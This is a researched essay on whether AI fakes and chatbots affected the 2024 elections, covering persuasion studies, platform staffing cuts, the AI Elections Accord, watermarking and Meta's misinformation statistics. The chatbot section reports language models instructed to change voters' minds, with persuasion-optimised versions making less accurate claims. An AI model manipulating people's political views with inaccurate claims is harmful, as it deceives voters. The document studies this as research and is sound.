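*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) makes the fullest argument that AI had little influence. For a fake to affect an election, someone has to make it, and voters have to see it, believe it and act on it. AI makes fakes easier to produce, but Simon and Altay argue that it does little to get them seen, believed or acted on.

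Limited attention is the main constraint on the influence of AI fakes. During a campaign, people already see more political messages than they can take in. In one Indian study that Simon and Altay cite, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-made content. Most people also get their news from a few sources they trust, and a fake from an unknown account has to compete with those.

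Demand may also limit the effect of AI fakes. The people who consume most misinformation tend to look for it because it suits what they already think. They had plenty before AI, and a miscaptioned photo or a plain lie is usually enough to satisfy them. If a shortage of convincing fakes never held misinformation back, making them easier to produce should not change much.

The last step is changing what people do, which even professional campaigns find very hard. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 49 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, campaigners spent eight months advertising on social media to 2 million persuadable voters, about 1.7 million of whom saw an average of 754 ads each. The campaign had small effects on turnout, which differed between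 groups of voters. These effects were distinguishable from zero but much smaller than commentators tend to assume.

This evidence is strong for ordinary advertising, but voters know that an ad is meant to persuade them, whereas a faked secret recording of a candidate planning fraud looks like new evidence. Simon and Altay reply that people judge evidence largely by its source, and that AI cannot make an unknown account trustworthy. This argument is weaker for Slovakia, where politicians shared the recording with their own followers.

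Simon and Altay were already sceptical in 2023, as were Kapoor and Narayanan. Both pairs gave their explanation before the elections, which counts in its favour. They had their own forecasts to defend when they reviewed the evidence, but much of that evidence came from other people.

### What the election results can show

In the elections where the Alan Turing Institute identified AI interference, it found no "clear signs of significant changes in election results" compared with candidates' expected performance based on polls, according to Government Technology. Its later work on the British, French and European Parliament elections also found no evidence of a meaningful effect.

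A test like this can only detect large effects. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a fake that moved half a percent of voters would not show up, though a shift that small can decide a close election. Simon and Altay accept that subtle effects are possible, but they think the evidence rules out strong, measurable ones, and that mass persuasion would have left traces in polls or turnout.

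De Nadal and Jančárik also object to some of the reasoning behind the sceptical view. Researchers can't see most of what people share on encrypted apps, so they may be underestimating how far misinformation travels. Studies that find low exposure often cover a limited range of countries, and Slovaks trust the news much less than many other Europeans. A small group that believes a falsehood can also have disproportionate political influence. These are reasonable grounds for uncertainty, but they aren't evidence that AI fakes changed votes.

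### Trust and the liar's dividend

Fakes can do damage without changing any votes, and Haidt and Schmidt expected them to. One way is through the liar's dividend, in which the existence of fakes makes it easier to dismiss real evidence. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that photos of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at an airport were AI fakes. Thousands of people had been there, and journalists had taken their own pictures (Atlantic Council, 2024). Some people found it suspicious that Harris's plane did not reflect the crowd, but the plane was angled away from it.

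An earlier case in India was harder to check. In April 2023 recordings emerged in which Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, the finance minister of Tamil Nadu state, seemed to criticise his own party. He said they had been fabricated with AI. The news site Rest of World asked experts to examine two clips, and they judged one authentic but could not determine whether the other was. Thiaga Rajan lost the finance ministry within weeks, so it is unclear whether his denial helped him.

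In experiments on American adults by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had seen it on video. That is mildly reassuring, though it could change as people get used to convincing fake video.

A German experiment cited by Simon and Altay suggests that fakes may also make people doubt other media. People who saw deepfakes found all types of media less credible afterwards, even once they knew the content was fake. But the experiment was small and measured only an immediate reaction, so it doesn't show that trust fell across a country in 2024, or that AI was the reason if it did. Simon and Altay think people may respond to doubt by relying more on sources they already trust, which would help established news organisations but could also help a trusted politician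 who lies.

Harassment is another harm that election results would not show. McKay, Tenove and colleagues warn in *Harmful Hallucinations* that generative AI makes it easier to intimidate candidates. Sexual deepfakes mostly target women and may push some of them out of public life. Comparing polls with results would not reveal that a woman had decided not to stand because of a deepfake.

### Can chatbots persuade voters?

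The strongest evidence that AI can change political opinions comes from studies of chatbot conversations, not deepfakes. One of the largest, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, and those in the main groups then discussed it with a model instructed to change their minds.

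The models moved opinions by an average of roughly nine points on a 100-point scale, and a version optimised for persuasion moved them by about 16. Conversation was more persuasive than a written message with a similar purpose. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little, which is evidence against Haidt and Schmidt's idea of an AI influencer built for each person. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

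Views about policy are easier to shift than views about candidates, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot about the 2024 presidential race. A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters about one and a half points towards Trump. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland shifted opposition voters by around ten points.

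These effects are much larger than those of most political ads. But the participants were paid, so they sat through an argument that many voters would have closed or never started. They also reported their opinions soon afterwards, whereas a campaign needs the change to last until election day and affect how people vote. Simon and Altay cite research that found chatbots can match human persuaders when people have to listen, but that traditional campaigning is still easier to scale. By their figures, only 7% of people used generative AI for news in 2025. The owner of a chatbot that many people already consult about politics would not have to find an audience as a campaign does, and could change what the chatbot argues for.

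## What the platforms did to protect voters

Schmidt expected the 2024 elections to be a mess because he thought social media companies were failing to protect their users. He pointed to their trust and safety teams, which were indeed shrinking. The companies introduced new rules for AI content before most of the elections, but outsiders had few ways to check how well those rules worked.

### Cuts to trust and safety teams

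The best staffing figures are for X, formerly Twitter, because Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, used its legal powers to demand them. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) compares X's global staffing the day before Elon Musk's takeover with its staffing seven months later, less than four weeks before Schmidt spoke to CNBC.

| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
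|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Content moderators, employees | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Content moderators, contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

X kept most of its moderators but lost four-fifths of its safety engineers, which probably hurt its automatic detection of fakes more than its review of user reports. Its median response time to reports of hateful tweets rose from 10 hours to 12. The regulator was asking about hate speech, so this is only indirect evidence about AI fakes. But Fortune (2023) reported that the January 2023 cuts also affected workers who handled misinformation policy.

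The figures for Meta and Google are patchier and come mostly from the press. AdExchanger (2023), summarising CNBC's reporting, said Meta had cut 200 content moderators and more than 100 employees who had worked on platform integrity. India TV (2023) relayed a report that Meta had also laid off most of a misinformation team of about 50, though the company said the rest were joining its trust and safety teams. Meta's *US 2024 Election Fact Sheet 2* gives a total of around 40,000 people working on safety. These cuts come to only about 1% of that, but the total covers every kind of safety work, and losing a few dozen misinformation specialists could matter much more for an election than the percentage suggests.

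Google cut at least a third of Jigsaw, a unit that builds moderation tools, according to Recruiting News Network (2023). The New York Times' *Combating Disinformation Wanes at Social Media Giants* cites a source who said the cuts at YouTube left one person in charge of misinformation policy worldwide.

The advocacy group Free Press (2023) counted more than 40,000 layoffs at Meta, Twitter and YouTube, but that figure includes every kind of job. Its count of 17 abandoned policies on hate and disinformation is more relevant. YouTube's reversal of its policy on false claims about the 2020 election was part of the same trend.

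Of these staffing figures, only Meta's own total extends past 2023, so it is unclear how large the teams were when most people voted. Just Security's *Multiple Threats Converge to Heighten Disinformation Risks to This Year’s US Elections* (2024) said companies were unlikely to be able to rebuild the teams in time. Some companies had outsourced the work to start-ups, which often had little influence over the platforms' design.

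### The AI Elections Accord and the new rules

Twenty technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, promising "reasonable precautions" against deceptive AI election content (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*). The accord eventually had 27 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X.

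The companies that signed the accord made eight commitments. They agreed to develop ways of marking AI content or proving that real content is authentic, to assess their models for election risks, and to detect deceptive content and deal with it. They also promised to share good practice with each other, publish their policies, consult outside experts and educate the public.

Companies faced no penalty for ignoring the pledges, which the Brennan Center (2024), a think tank at New York University's law school, called "entirely unenforceable". Lawrence Norden, who works there, told Governing that the accord also did not mention open-source tools. That is a serious gap, because one of the main fears in 2023 was that anybody could run an open model at home, where no company could refuse a request.

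Google required election advertisers to disclose realistic AI-made or altered content. Meta did the same from January 2024 and said it would reject ads that broke the rule. Meta also barred political campaigns from using its own generative AI ad tools, Hammer reported.

For ordinary posts, the companies relied on labels and watermarks. The AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), a collection of the signatories' own reports, describes their measures. OpenAI attached a record of origin to DALL·E 3 images using the C2PA industry standard. Google put hidden watermarks in AI-made text, audio, images and video. TikTok and LinkedIn began reading C2PA records and labelling the content, and in May Meta started labelling images from other companies' generators when it detected such signals. YouTube and TikTok required uploaders to disclose realistic AI content.

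These labels work best when people aren't trying to deceive anyone, because someone making a malicious fake can choose a generator that adds no mark or remove the mark afterwards. Experts told CyberScoop that watermarking was immature and easy to bypass. Rappler reported that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, conceded that people could tamper with watermarks. Adobe, which helped found the C2PA standard, told a US senator that it did not think detection tools were accurate enough yet.

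Companies also limited what their chatbots would do. Google restricted answers to election questions in its Bard chatbot and many of its other AI products. OpenAI was less restrictive. ChatGPT directed people who asked about voter registration or polling places to official websites, and the company banned using its tools to campaign or impersonate officials. These limits probably spared some voters wrong information about how to vote, but Schmidt was talking about false content on social media.

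### What outsiders could check

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the main outside review of the accord, draws on three sets of company statements: replies to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, progress updates on the accord's website, and answers to the Brennan Center's own questions. 85% of companies gave Warner some information, fewer than half supplied a progress update, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. On average, companies reported on 66.4% of the eight commitments.

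The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed companies' paperwork and, according to its method notes, accepted all their claims as true. The reviewers did not test any image generators or look for fakes on any platform. They rated a commitment "not met" if a company didn't report on it, and about two-thirds of those ratings were for reports that companies never submitted. Google got full marks for public education based on its letter to Warner, which included details such as a €25 million investment, but only partial marks based on its vaguer progress update. The ratings therefore can't prove that a company did nothing or that its safeguards worked.

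The companies' reports often lacked detail. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform", without describing any specific measures. According to the Brennan Center's company ratings (2025), Adobe, which makes the Firefly image generator, gave no information about testing its models for election risks.

The platforms' protections missed a lot. None of the AI-flagged posts by American candidates that Gueorguieva and colleagues checked on X disclosed the use of AI. In Britain, a doctored video of the Labour politician Wes Streeting insulting a colleague got tens of thousands of views on X, according to Calabrese and Müller (2025), in *The Election Year 2024 and Tech Policy Around the World*. They also report that TikTok, which bans political ads, failed to remove or label paid posts by influencers promoting Călin Georgescu in Romania. TikTok said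 it had blocked more than 400,000 spam accounts there. Deepfakes were not the main problem in Romania, but TikTok's failure to catch paid campaigning on that scale left voters poorly protected.

Free Press (2024) concluded just before the American vote that conditions online were worse than in earlier election cycles. Free Press campaigns for stricter moderation. Its study covered election protection in general, so it offers little evidence about AI.

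Clegg (2024), in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, reported that in the month before the American election, Meta blocked 590,000 requests to its image generator for pictures of Trump, Harris, Biden and the two vice-presidential candidates. This is evidence that the filter worked, but Clegg did not say how many such requests succeeded, and many of the blocked ones may have been harmless jokes or repeated attempts by the same people.

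### Meta's "less than 1%"

Clegg also wrote that during the main elections of 2024, ratings of AI content about politics, elections and social issues made up "less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation". People cite this statistic more often than any other as proof that the AI threat was exaggerated. The elections included those in the US, India, Indonesia, Britain, Brazil and the European Union.

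Meta's outside fact-checking partners made the ratings, as Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024) noted, so the 1% is a share of the content they chose to check and judged to be misinformation. Unchecked posts are not counted, and fact-checkers can review only a tiny part of what people post. They may not always realise that something is AI-made, and they can't see most private WhatsApp messages because those are encrypted.

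The two parts of the fraction do not seem to match, either. As worded, it divides AI content about politics and social topics by misinformation on every subject, including health hoaxes. Suppose fact-checkers rated 10,000 items as misinformation, 3,000 of them political, and 90 of those political items were AI-made. Meta could truthfully report 0.9%, but AI's share of political misinformation would be 3%. This may partly explain why the News Literacy Project's figure for the American presidential race was higher, at 6%.

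Clegg gave no absolute numbers. PetaPixel's *Meta Claims AI Content Was Less than 1% of Election Misinformation* (2024) pointed out that he did not discuss how often people saw the content. A convincing fake with ten million views would count the same as one that hardly anybody saw.

The figure is still useful because it agrees with other counts that found far more conventional misinformation than AI fakes, and because Meta's fact-checkers worked in many countries. But it applies only to Meta. According to CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, no other social media platform published a full account of how common such content was. X, YouTube and Snapchat released nothing comparable. TikTok shared information about the AI content it removed for breaking its rules, but that doesn't show how much was left. X is the most important omission because it had cut its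 safety staff heavily and AI-made images were common there.

### Did the warning defeat itself?

One defence of Schmidt is that companies and governments heeded the warnings and put safeguards in place, which prevented the mess he had predicted. Another possibility is that the safeguards were weak and AI fakes did little damage anyway.

An analysis by the Munich Security Conference (2024) gives some support to both views. Its analysts listed four reasons why AI disinformation had mostly been ineffective by September 2024, the first being action by lawmakers and companies. They thought the companies' efforts had been "somewhat piecemeal" but had probably made effective fakes harder to produce. Their other three reasons don't depend on platforms protecting voters: that campaigns feared for their reputations, that most voters had firm preferences and saw little disinformation, and that AI tools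 were not yet good enough to replace familiar methods.

The timing fits the first explanation, because many of the AI rules and the accord came after a year of warnings. Calabrese and Müller also think the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms assess and reduce risks to elections, helped keep the situation under control in Europe, even though regulators had barely begun to enforce it. The Munich analysts also mention the EU's AI Act, but it did not yet apply. Schmidt's influence is harder to detect. Many others gave similar warnings, and the accord did not include his proposal that platforms verify the people behind accounts.

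Some evidence suggests that safeguards also affected where people posted. Clegg said that influence operations had moved much of their activity to platforms with fewer protections, and that fake videos linked to Russia appeared on X and Telegram instead of Meta's apps. Meta has an interest in saying so. If Clegg is right, Meta protected its own users partly by pushing these operations onto other platforms, and the damage was probably greater on X and Telegram.

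Comparing the same fake on X and Facebook would help test whether platform safeguards kept the harm small. If they did, the fake should have stayed up longer on X, reached a larger share of users and fooled more of them. If the main limits were voters' attention and their resistance to persuasion, it should have had little effect on either platform. Nobody seems to have made this comparison properly, but what we know about X favours the second explanation. AI images were common there and enforcement was weak, yet researchers have not shown that fakes on X changed votes. AI-made images on X also drew few views in Canada's 2025 election.

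Cheap fakes, such as miscaptioned photos, also suggest that a shortage of convincing AI fakes is not what saved the 2024 elections. Rules about AI did nothing to stop them, and they were several times as common as AI fakes in the collections that counted both. If the shortage had saved the elections, cheap fakes should have done much of the damage instead.

I would not rule out the first explanation entirely, because a comparison between platforms misses some safeguards. When OpenAI refuses to make a picture of a real politician, it protects people on X as well as on Facebook.

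X's users also differ from Facebook's in age and politics, so it is hard to attribute any difference between the platforms to moderation. A better test would follow one platform before and after it changed its rules in some countries but not others. That would require data from the platforms, and Calabrese and Müller note that X has refused to provide data that EU law entitles researchers to see.

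### Protection since 2024

In January 2025, Meta dropped its third-party fact-checkers in the United States, though not in other countries, and handed the job to users through Community Notes, a system that X had popularised. In a survey of around 7,000 active users, reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Rise in 'Harmful Content' Since Meta Policy Rollbacks, Survey Shows*, respondents described a surge in harmful content. The survey measured what users noticed, and it covered hate speech as well as falsehoods. Meta can also no longer produce its "less than 1%" figure for American elections in the same way, because it has no ratings from American fact-checkers to count.

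Layoffs and policy rollbacks continued at other companies, according to Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025). The accord covered only the 2024 elections, and Just Security called for a longer-term replacement with concrete benchmarks.

Labelling still depends heavily on people admitting that they used AI. In September 2024, before the American vote, Meta made its "AI info" label less visible by moving it into the post's menu when AI had only edited the content. Most of the AI-made ads that the Wesleyan Media Project counted in the 2026 American campaign carried no AI disclaimer, though many of them ran on television. In the EU, Google and Meta decided to stop carrying political ads rather than comply with new transparency rules that took effect in October 2025, so their disclosure rules for such ads now cover little there.

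Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires people and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose them, with lighter requirements for obvious satire and art. Under the Act as passed in 2024, this duty applies from 2 August 2026, more than two years after the European Parliament elections. It does not cover purely personal, non-professional use, and it falls on whoever makes the deepfake, not on the platform that spreads it. A political party that publishes a deepfake would have to label it, but regulators would have to find the maker of an anonymous one, like the Slovak recording, before they could enforce the duty.
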